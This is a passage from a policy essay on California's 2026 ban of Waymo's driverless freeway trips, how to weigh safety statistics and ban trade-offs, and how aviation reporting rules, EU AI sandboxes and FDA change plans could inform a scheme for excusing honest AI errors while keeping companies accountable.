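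Five days later the DMV issued its order, which became public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told reporters that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

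Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. It said it did so to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also said that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". Its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million rides a week, continued. The DMV said it would keep the restriction until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem, but as of mid-November the agency had not given a date.

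### Restrictions under the April 2026 rules

The ban is the kind of smaller penalty that the DMV's April 2026 rules allow. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls these penalties "targeted operational restrictions". They can cover fleet size, hours, area, speed, weather and type of road.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of the rules that covers commercial service, normally requires the DMV to give a company 30 days' notice before restricting its permit, but lets it act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force while the company waits. A company that received an order on 11 November and asked for a hearing on the fifth day would be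 due one by 7 December. The company can also send the DMV data on how it has corrected the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

The DMV's stated reasons for restricting Waymo were all about how its cars drove. Misrepresenting safety information, as Cruise did, is a separate ground for immediate suspension.

The rules also give the DMV better information about dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. The agency used to collect "disengagement" reports, which listed every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that companies will instead report failures of the driving system. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must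 send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

The provisions on restrictions do not require the DMV to compare the hazard with the harm that human drivers would do on the same trips. Unlike the statutes that Huber criticised, they do not forbid the comparison.

### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates alongside a baseline for human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo gives.

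| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Three serious crashes is a small number, but it is statistically compatible with a true average of at most about nine over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the baseline. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because human drivers would have had only two or three over that distance at Koopman's figure of about one death per 100 million miles.

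Waymo builds the baseline in several steps:

1. It takes police crash records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. For crashes with any injury, it adds an allowance for those that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates these at 32% of the total. Waymo makes no such allowance for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes the human drivers look a little better than they are.
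3. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense parts of the city, where human drivers also crash more often.

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The choice of city affects the comparison more. Waymo's cars have similar injury crash rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human baseline is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. Even if the San Francisco baseline were twice as high as it should be, the reduction there would still be 80%.

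Most of the supporting research comes from Waymo itself. Its researchers described the baseline in a 2024 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, and applied it to the first 7.1 million miles in another paper. The 2026 figures use these methods for far more driving. Outsiders can check part of the work because the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo lists the ones it used. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re instead compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than among human drivers. Waymo staff co-authored that study, so it was not fully independent.

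Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another doubt in Sataua's article. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from several years ago may be a poor guide to the safety of today's cars. An older copy of Waymo's safety page, with data to December 2025, offers some reassurance. The injury reduction was already 82%, after 170.7 million miles. The count of serious crashes was also three, so there were apparently none in the first half of 2026, although human drivers would have been expected to have about 20. A few may still be added, because Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has the police report.

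All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the streets of these cities.

### Why the street figures do not settle the freeway question

Waymo says its comparison is for surface streets, so the 82% and 95% figures do not show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways. There are reasons to expect a smaller advantage there.

Much of Waymo's safety advantage on city streets comes from avoiding types of crash that are rare on freeways. Collisions at intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists bring the total to 531, or 63%. For all other types together, the reduction is about 67%, compared with 82% overall. That would still be a large improvement, but these crashes also happened on city streets, mostly at lower speeds. Human drivers also crash less often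 per mile on freeways than in cities, so the software has less room to improve on them.

These figures do not show when a car drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, to match the way police count vehicles. If a Waymo swerved through a row of cones and a truck hit a worker while avoiding it, Waymo's crash rate would not change. Crash statistics would also leave out nearly all cases like those federal regulators have looked into in Austin, where Waymos failed to yield to school buses.

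Waymo could fill part of the gap by publishing its freeway miles and crashes alongside the human crash rate on the same freeways. It might not yet have driven far enough to show much about serious crashes. If human drivers had one serious crash every 10 million freeway miles, an invented but plausible rate, Waymo would need to drive about 30 million freeway miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident of doing at least as well.

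### How a ban changes the number of injuries

A ban prevents the crashes that driverless cars would have had on the freeway, but it adds the crashes of whatever replaces those trips. Suppose it removes M million miles of driverless travel. A share s of those miles moves to human drivers, and the rest of the travel does not happen. If driverless cars have d injury crashes per million freeway miles and human drivers have h, the ban prevents M × d crashes and causes M × s × h. It increases harm only if

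d < s × h.

As an invented example, let M be 10, d be 0.4 and h be 1.0, so that driverless cars are two and a half times as safe. A ban prevents four crashes. If 50% of the miles move to human drivers, they have five crashes and the ban does harm. If only 30% move, they have three, and the ban reduces injuries even though it removes the safer cars, because fewer people travel. (It also costs them the trips, which this sum ignores.)

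In practice, many passengers would take a Waymo by ordinary streets instead. Let u be the share of miles that moves there and c the driverless crash rate on streets. There is also the danger to road workers, w, from incursions that have not yet hurt anyone and so do not show up in d. The ban now increases harm if

d + w < s × h + u × c.

The table uses the same invented rates and sets c at 0.7, which is close to Waymo's real figure. It assumes that the street and freeway routes are the same length.

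| Assumptions, for 10 million freeway miles | Injuries if freeway trips continue | Injuries under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of miles move to human drivers | 4 | 3 |
| 50% move to human drivers | 4 | 5 |
| 50% move to human drivers and 40% to driverless cars on streets | 4 | 7.8 |
| As above, with 10 work-zone incursions that each have a 1-in-20 chance of injuring a worker | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| As above, counting a worker's injury as ten ordinary ones | 9 | 7.8 |

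Counting the street trips makes the ban look much worse, because a driverless car may well have more injury crashes per mile on streets, among pedestrians and cross traffic, than on a freeway. Counting the risk to road workers can reverse that result, because they are on foot beside fast traffic and a car that hits one is likely to cause far more harm than the average injury crash.

The real rate of incursions was probably higher than one per million freeway miles, at least in the spring. Waymo's mileage totals for Phoenix and the Bay Area grew by about 52 million between December and June, an average of roughly 17.5 million every two months. At that pace, the thirteen incursions in April and May would be one per 1.3 million miles. Only some of those miles were on freeways. If a fifth were, the rate was one incursion per 270,000 freeway miles.

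Nobody knows how likely such an incursion is to injure a worker. Waymo is right that the three cars on Route 101 hurt no one, but three harmless incursions are statistically compatible with a chance of injury as high as 63% per incursion. If the 13 spring cases were also harmless, the chance could still be as high as 17%. With 37 incursions, a 1-in-20 chance would mean about two injured workers. The ban would then still do more harm than good if a worker's injury counted the same as any other injury, but it would clearly reduce harm overall if each worker's injury counted as ten.

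The totals also don't show who gets hurt. Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo and get some benefit from it, while road workers do neither, so a regulator might reasonably protect workers first even if total injuries rose slightly.

### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled a similar choice for the whole country in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison for hundreds of possible futures, which varied in how quickly the public adopted the cars and how quickly the software improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some, the long-term difference was more than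 half a million lives.

A 10% improvement in safety can matter a lot if releasing the cars speeds up later improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars would take over driving that now kills 1,000 people a year. If they are released when they are 10% safer, they save 100 lives a year for five years. They are then 75% safer and save 750 a year. If private testing would have improved them just as fast, waiting for the 75% standard leads to 500 more deaths. But if the software needs public use to improve that quickly, and testing alone would take 15 years, waiting leads to 8,000 more deaths. The slower improvement accounts for 7,500 of these, and the loss of the initial 10% gain accounts for the other 500.

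The model supports early release only if the cars are safer than human drivers at the start. On city streets, Waymo has already passed RAND's 75% standard for injuries, though RAND's model counted deaths. Nobody has published evidence that Waymo has passed the 10% standard on freeways. The result would also change if an early disaster provoked the public reaction that Wansley feared.

The harm from slower learning should be fairly small in Waymo's case, and much smaller than under a ban on all its driving. Its cars still drive millions of miles a month on streets, and it can test on freeways with a specialist in the driver's seat. Waymo loses freeway income and some experience of fully driverless operation, but it can still collect the data it needs to fix this fault.

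### Whether the ban was justified

The DMV's best reason for the ban is that it had already tried a milder measure. It restricted Waymo in May, the company updated its software, and the DMV let the cars back. Three months later they were driving into work zones again. The DMV would have had little reason to expect a different result from a second promise on the same terms. As with Cruise, every car running the same software might also repeat the mistake.

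Stricter entry review would probably not have caught the problem. Under the new rules, a company that wants to add a type of road must first test for 25,000 miles and submit an updated safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. At one incursion per 270,000 miles, there would be about a 90% chance of completing a test of that length without an incursion. Some faults will appear only in wide use, so the DMV needs a way to respond to them quickly without closing the whole service.

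Waymo's defenders can fairly object that the DMV banned every driverless freeway trip in California, day and night, over two incidents in the Bay Area. The rules would have let the agency limit the cars to certain hours or stretches of road, for instance by keeping them away from scheduled closures. But road crews and police also close lanes at short notice, and avoiding scheduled closures would not have helped the car in the traffic break, which failed to respond properly to moving patrol cars. A time limit on the ban, or a promise to review it within a month, would have been a more practical way to limit its harm.

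The DMV could also have explained why it thought the ban would reduce harm overall. Its public statement described the danger to workers but gave no estimate of how passengers would travel instead. The agency may have had good reason to act before making one, since one more incursion could have killed someone, but that reason becomes weaker the longer the ban lasts.

Reimer would set a higher standard for companies that want to expand, telling Sataua that driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, largely because the public expects more of machines. Reimer may be right about public opinion, but the standard would do harm as a legal requirement. If "magnitudes" means at least ten times safer, Waymo meets the standard on city streets for serious crashes, where its rate is about a nineteenth of the human rate, but not for injuries, where its rate is between a fifth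 and a sixth of the human rate. Applied to city streets, the requirement would have kept out cars that avoided 841 injury crashes.

It is harder to decide whether the November incursions were honest errors. The DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything, and the company did not ignore a known danger, since it had paused its service, recalled its cars and tried to correct the fault. But it knew in July that its case for resuming service depended entirely on the update, so it should have tested the update with particular care. It is unclear whether it did. Calling the incidents "largely isolated" after 13 cases in the spring was not reassuring either.

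The ban is at most a weak example of entrenchment. It must have returned some trips to human drivers, but nobody has shown whether they or Waymo's cars are safer on freeways, and the DMV let more than half a million weekly rides continue. Much of the lost service was also outside California, where Waymo chose to stop. Waymo may have feared more orders, but it would also have stopped if it doubted its own software, since its cars in Phoenix could make the same mistake as those in Burlingame.

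Waymo now has to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Total mileage is a poor measure of this because most freeway miles contain neither. The DMV could instead ask how often the cars enter a closure when they approach one. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 approaches, Waymo would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure, counting every time the specialist had to take over as a failure. It could collect these on real freeways at different hours and in different weather, and stage closures to test the rarer layouts.

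## How AI rules can excuse honest errors and still hold people to account

A driverless car records its own mistakes, but a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may be the only person who knows. Aviation regulators want to hear about such mistakes before one causes a death, so for half a century they have excused some of the people who report their own. Lawmakers are now trying something similar with AI, but their rules mostly protect companies, which have different things to lose than pilots do when they admit a mistake.

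### Reporting mistakes to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. Within months it arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more freely if they could stay anonymous. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod.

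Anyone can send a report, including pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects their identities. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that has the sender's name on it and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and it states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

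The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the necessary competence or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
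- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot who has used the waiver once may not be able to use it again for five years.

The waiver and anonymity encourage different pilots to report. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA noticed a mistake, and expects a 60-day suspension if it did. Filling in the form saves that pilot an average of six days of suspension. A pilot who is certain that nobody noticed gains nothing from the waiver, but because the report is anonymous, filing it does the pilot no harm.

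The program does not protect everyone who sends in a form. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. In a ruling published by Justia, an appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but did not dispute that the violation was deliberate. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, has also refused the waiver for conduct that was neither deliberate nor "inadvertent", according to the law firm Shackelford. A pilot who doesn't bother to check the day's airspace notices, for instance, might enter a closed area without meaning to, but would have knowingly taken a chance.

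The exclusion of accidents would cause the most trouble in a rule for AI. Two pilots can make the same slip, and only the one who hits something loses the protection. An AI rule with this exclusion would protect companies that report near misses but not those whose tools miss a cancer or injure a pedestrian, the errors that companies most fear reporting.

### Europe's "just culture"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes much of this reporting compulsory. Pilots, engineers, controllers and other listed staff must report any event that may pose a significant risk, within 72 hours of learning of it. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the employer analyses the event and finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the first report and should normally send final results within three months.

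The EU calls its approach a "just culture". Front-line staff should not face punishment for conduct that fits their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts "are not tolerated". A trainee therefore gets more leeway than a captain who makes the same mistake.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None under this program | Listed staff must report significant risks |
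| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours |
| Earlier violations | Disqualify the pilot for five years | No such condition |
| Accidents | Not covered | Covered |
| Authority learns of the error from another source | It waives the penalty if the conditions hold | It may bring a case, but may not use the report against the reporter |
| Conduct that loses protection | Deliberate violations, crimes, lack of competence | Wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk |

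The EU's protections do not affect national criminal law, so a prosecutor can still bring charges. Authorities can also take any action that safety requires, even when they are barred from punishing anyone.

The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that people were sending more reports, and that the reports were better and more complete. But the Commission was judging a law it had proposed, and the duty to report could have increased the number of reports even without any protection for the people making them. The Commission also found that authorities and companies had trouble applying just culture. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a student thesis, concluded that Europeans were unlikely ever to agree on one boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Engineers who cannot tell where that boundary lies have a reason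 not to report their errors.

These counts don't show that flying became safer. People may send more reports because they make more mistakes or because they have become more candid. Aircraft, training and traffic control also changed over the same decades. The argument for protection is strongest when only the person who made the mistake knows about it, since the authorities would otherwise hear nothing.

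### Europe's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to run or join at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a company can develop and test a new system for a limited time before selling it. The company and the supervising authority agree on a plan, which can include tests on real users. British financial regulators first used the idea in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026).

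Paragraph 12 of the European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* separates compensation from punishment. A company in a sandbox stays liable under ordinary law for any damage its tests do to other people. But authorities may not fine it for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It is protected from fines under other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance. A company therefore needs every relevant authority to take part, or it will face the same problem as the American banks whose regulators tolerated pilot projects but could not make commitments on behalf of prosecutors.

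The supervising authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can effectively reduce a serious risk. It also writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. The public sees the report only if both the company and the authority agree.

This division is sensible, but Article 57 does not require anyone to measure how often the old method fails. An authority could end a test because the new system hurt three people, without knowing whether the old method would have hurt ten.

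Companies have had little chance to use the protection so far. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed several of the Act's deadlines. Member states now have until August 2027 to get a sandbox running, a year longer than before. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until then, makers of high-risk systems face few fines that the protection could spare them. The detailed rules for sandboxes were still a draft when the EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on them in March.

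Spain has the longest record of running an AI sandbox. According to a count that Marcelin cites, it was the only member state with a working one in August 2025, and 16 others had not announced any plans. Companies in the Spanish scheme received training, adapted 12 high-risk systems and then had them checked against the Act. The scheme closed in June 2026 after spending about €4.3 million, according to El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa* (2026). That is roughly €360,000 per system. The scheme produced practical guides for other companies. But the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so Spain could not test whether a promise of no fines makes companies experiment more or admit more errors.

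Governments still back regulatory sandboxes. On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the non-binding proposal behind that agreement as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) leaves open whether AI sandboxes will deliver either the innovation or the safety their supporters promise.

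### A US proposal to waive federal rules

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also supports sandboxes, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Delaware has passed a bill to open one. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a broader federal bill, the SANDBOX Act. Under it, AI companies could ask for waivers from federal regulations that hindered them, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that companies would escape accountability and treat Americans as test subjects.

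The objection is stronger against this bill than against Article 57. The EU keeps its rules in place during a test and gives up only the fine, so an authority can still tell a company that it is breaking the rules. A waiver removes the obligation itself, and if that obligation was to report malfunctions, the agency would also lose the evidence it needed to decide whether to renew the waiver. Ten years is also a long time without checking whether the exemption is still worthwhile.

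### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA has dealt with a different problem, the delay in correcting a device after approval. A maker that wants to change an approved device normally has to send the change for review, and doctors keep using the older version, with its faults, until the review is finished.

Under a 2022 law, the maker of an AI device can avoid some of these reviews with a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker describes its planned changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The plan must set performance requirements for the changed device and may require the maker to notify users. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these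 plans for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to specify and validate each change beforehand and then carry it out exactly as planned.

Few makers seem to have used the plans early on. The software vendor IntuitionLabs quotes a June 2026 figure of about 1,450 AI devices authorised by the FDA, and cites a study that found low use of the plans. The study stopped at 2024, only two years after the law, so uptake may have grown since.

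A change plan does not excuse errors or limit anyone's liability, so it is not a safe harbour. It also helps only with changes that the maker foresaw, such as retraining its software on new scans every six months, and not with repairs to faults that nobody expected.

### Five decisions after an error

After an AI tool hurts someone, authorities and courts face five decisions: whether the victim gets compensation, what the company must disclose, what it must fix, whether to restrict the tool, and whether to punish anyone. A single penalty can combine these decisions, as when California suspended Cruise both for a software fault and for what the company had left out of its account. The proposal below is meant to keep them separate. It borrows from the rules above but does not describe any existing law.

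Compensation should not depend on whether the error was honest, because the victim's injury is the same either way. But the test for compensation should be the same for the new tool as for the old method. If patients can easily win compensation for a software error but not for a nurse's, a hospital has the same reason for avoiding the software as Jane, the inventive doctor, had for avoiding her own treatment.

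A company should also have to disclose every serious error, since nobody can tell an honest one from a dishonest one without the facts. Disclosure has to cost the company less than silence, which means that

cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding.

Suppose that reporting a fault costs a company $3 million in repairs and lost sales, and the company sees a 20% chance that someone will find the fault anyway. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed $15 million to make reporting the less expensive choice on average. Waiving the fine for a disclosed error reduces the cost of reporting, but the company still loses customers, so the law also needs the penalty for hiding.

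The anonymity that NASA offers would not work here, because an injured patient needs to know which tool failed and who made it. A supervisor could instead give the patient the facts of the event, while promising not to base a fine on the company's own analysis of what went wrong. Without that promise, company lawyers will make the analysis as short as they can.

The order to fix a fault should ignore honesty altogether. Software repeats a fault however careful its makers were.

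A restriction should depend on what the tool is likely to do next. The company's honesty matters only indirectly, because a supervisor cannot estimate the tool's danger if the company hides its failures. The restriction should also fit the fault, as when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving on ordinary streets.

Fines should depend on whether the error was honest. A company that took reasonable care, reported promptly and had not ignored a known fault should pay no fine. This standard is stricter than the EU's for pilots, who lose their protection only for something close to gross negligence. The difference seems fair, since a pilot may have seconds to react, while a company has months to test its software and can pay people to look for mistakes.

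### An example with hospital alerts

The figures in this example are invented. On the ordinary wards of a group of hospitals, patients suddenly become dangerously ill 2,000 times a year. Nurses who check patients every few hours miss 200 of these emergencies. The hospitals buy software that reads patients' monitors continuously, and they cut back on the nurses' checks. The software misses only 120 emergencies, but it relies heavily on a racing pulse, which patients who take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, often do not develop. Experienced nurses seldom make this mistake.

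| Patients | Emergencies a year | Missed by nurses | Missed by the software | Missed if nurses still check patients on beta blockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On beta blockers | 200 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| All others | 1,800 | 180 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 90 |

The hospitals, the maker and the supervisor agree on the baseline of 200 misses before the software goes into use. They also agree on what counts as a missed emergency, so that the maker cannot change the definition after seeing the results. The software must not raise more false alarms than the nurses do, because without that limit it could catch every emergency by sounding an alert for every patient.

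An auditor, paid from a levy on all makers, counts the misses from records of deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care, because the software's own log doesn't include the emergencies it missed. With 2,000 emergencies under each method, the fall from 200 misses to 120 is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 46 to 114 fewer misses.

After three months, there have been about 50 emergencies among patients on beta blockers. Nurses would have missed about five, but the auditor finds that the software missed 12. If the software were as good as the nurses, a result this bad would happen only about once in 300 times. But if the auditor is tracking 20 groups, there is a 6% chance that at least one would look this bad by chance, so the result is a reason to investigate but not yet proof of a fault. The maker's engineers soon find the cause.

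The maker has 72 hours to report the fault, 30 days to send a preliminary analysis and three months to finish it, as in European aviation. The clock starts when the maker "knew or should have known" about the fault, a phrase borrowed from the FAA. Otherwise a maker could protect itself by not looking for faults.

Nurses then go back to checking patients on beta blockers, and the software still monitors everyone else. With this arrangement, the hospitals miss 90 emergencies a year, fewer than with the software alone or the nurses alone. If the supervisor instead withdrew the software completely for 90 days, the hospitals would miss about 27 more emergencies in that time than under the narrow restriction.

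The restriction needs an end date, because a supervisor has little to gain from lifting it. By the ninetieth day, the supervisor must lift it or publish reasons for extending it. To inform this decision, the maker runs the corrected software on recordings of 300 past emergencies in patients on beta blockers. If the software misses no more than 20, the supervisor can be at least 95% confident that the software's true miss rate is below the nurses' 10%. The recordings won't show how nurses respond to the new alerts, so the auditor keeps counting afterwards.

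The maker's protection from fines also expires, after two years. By then the old baseline may no longer be a fair comparison, because the nurses have lost practice at spotting emergencies or a cheaper method has appeared. The maker can apply again with a new baseline.

Patients receive compensation throughout. Suppose a successful claim is worth $100,000, and only one in five patients whose emergencies nurses miss can prove negligence. Every patient whose emergency the software misses can win by using its records. The hospitals would then pay $4 million a year if they used nurses and $12 million if they used the software, even though the software misses 80 fewer emergencies.

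| Rule | Yearly cost with nurses | Yearly cost with software |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software's victims are sure of payment | $4 million | $12 million |
| One in five victims wins under either method | $4 million | $2.4 million |
| Every victim wins under either method | $20 million | $12 million |

Both equal rules give the hospitals a reason to adopt the software. Paying only one victim in five is cheaper, but it leaves 96 of the software's 120 victims with nothing. Paying everyone is fairer to patients, but a legislature would have to fund the payments or require the hospitals to insure against them.

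So far the maker has made an honest error and pays no fine. It would lose that protection if its engineers had noticed the beta-blocker problem during testing and its managers had left it out of their submission. The supervisor could then fine it for both the misses and the concealment.

Repetition is harder to define, but it should depend on the cause of the error. Suppose the maker corrects the fault, and the software then starts missing patients with pacemakers, which can also keep the pulse steady. This should count as a repeat, even if the maker calls it a new fault because the patients are different. The cause is the same, and anyone who understood the first failure should have checked for the second. A rule that counted any missed emergency as a repeat would probably end the protection within a week or two.

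### Objections to the scheme

The auditor removes much of the danger that companies will judge their own safety, but the company that makes the software still knows exactly how the auditor counts. The company could tune the software to sound an alert two minutes before a cardiac arrest, so that the emergency counts as caught even though the alert came too late for anyone to help. The agreed definition should require enough warning for a doctor to act, perhaps 30 minutes. Supervisors should also publish the auditor's figures, whether or not the company agrees, so that outside researchers can look for such tricks.

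Companies may also win over their supervisors. An authority that has guided a product for two years will not want it to fail, and Article 57 already directs authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. Countries may also compete for companies. Marcelin warns that AI companies could deliberately choose the least strict sandbox, which Ahern (2025) calls "sandbox arbitrage". One partial answer, used in aviation, is to keep the people who collect reports apart from the people who enforce the rules. The FAA reimburses NASA for supporting the reporting system, but NASA pays for the system's director to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2017). An auditor for AI could have a similar arrangement. This would not help much in a small country, where the few people who understand the technology may all have worked for the same companies.

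A lower total of missed emergencies can hide harm to a particular group. In the hospital example, the software misses 80 fewer patients overall but 30 more who take beta blockers, and those patients have no reason to accept this for the sake of the others. The scheme protects them by giving each group its own baseline, but this works only for groups large enough to measure. If a group has 20 emergencies a year, nurses who miss 10% would miss about two. Software that misses 25% has about a 40% chance of missing four or fewer, which would not look alarming. Auditors could combine data from many hospitals, but some groups will still be too small. For those groups, the maker should have to show before launch why the software ought to work. If the maker can't, nurses should keep checking those patients.

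The most serious objection is that one fault can affect every hospital using the software at once. Suppose 100 hospital groups of the same size use it, so that it monitors for about 550 emergencies a day and prevents an average of 8,000 misses a year. If nurses have stopped making their old rounds and an update then silences every alert for two days, the hospitals could miss about 1,100 emergencies. The old rounds would have caught about nine in ten of them.

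The maker can limit this danger by releasing each update to 5% of hospitals first. The same two-day failure would then affect about 55 emergencies. The FDA could make gradual release a condition of a change control plan, and hospitals could keep enough nurses trained to take over when the software fails. Both precautions cost money and delay good updates. A maker that skipped gradual release to save time would not have taken reasonable care, so it should lose its protection even if it reported the failure within the hour.
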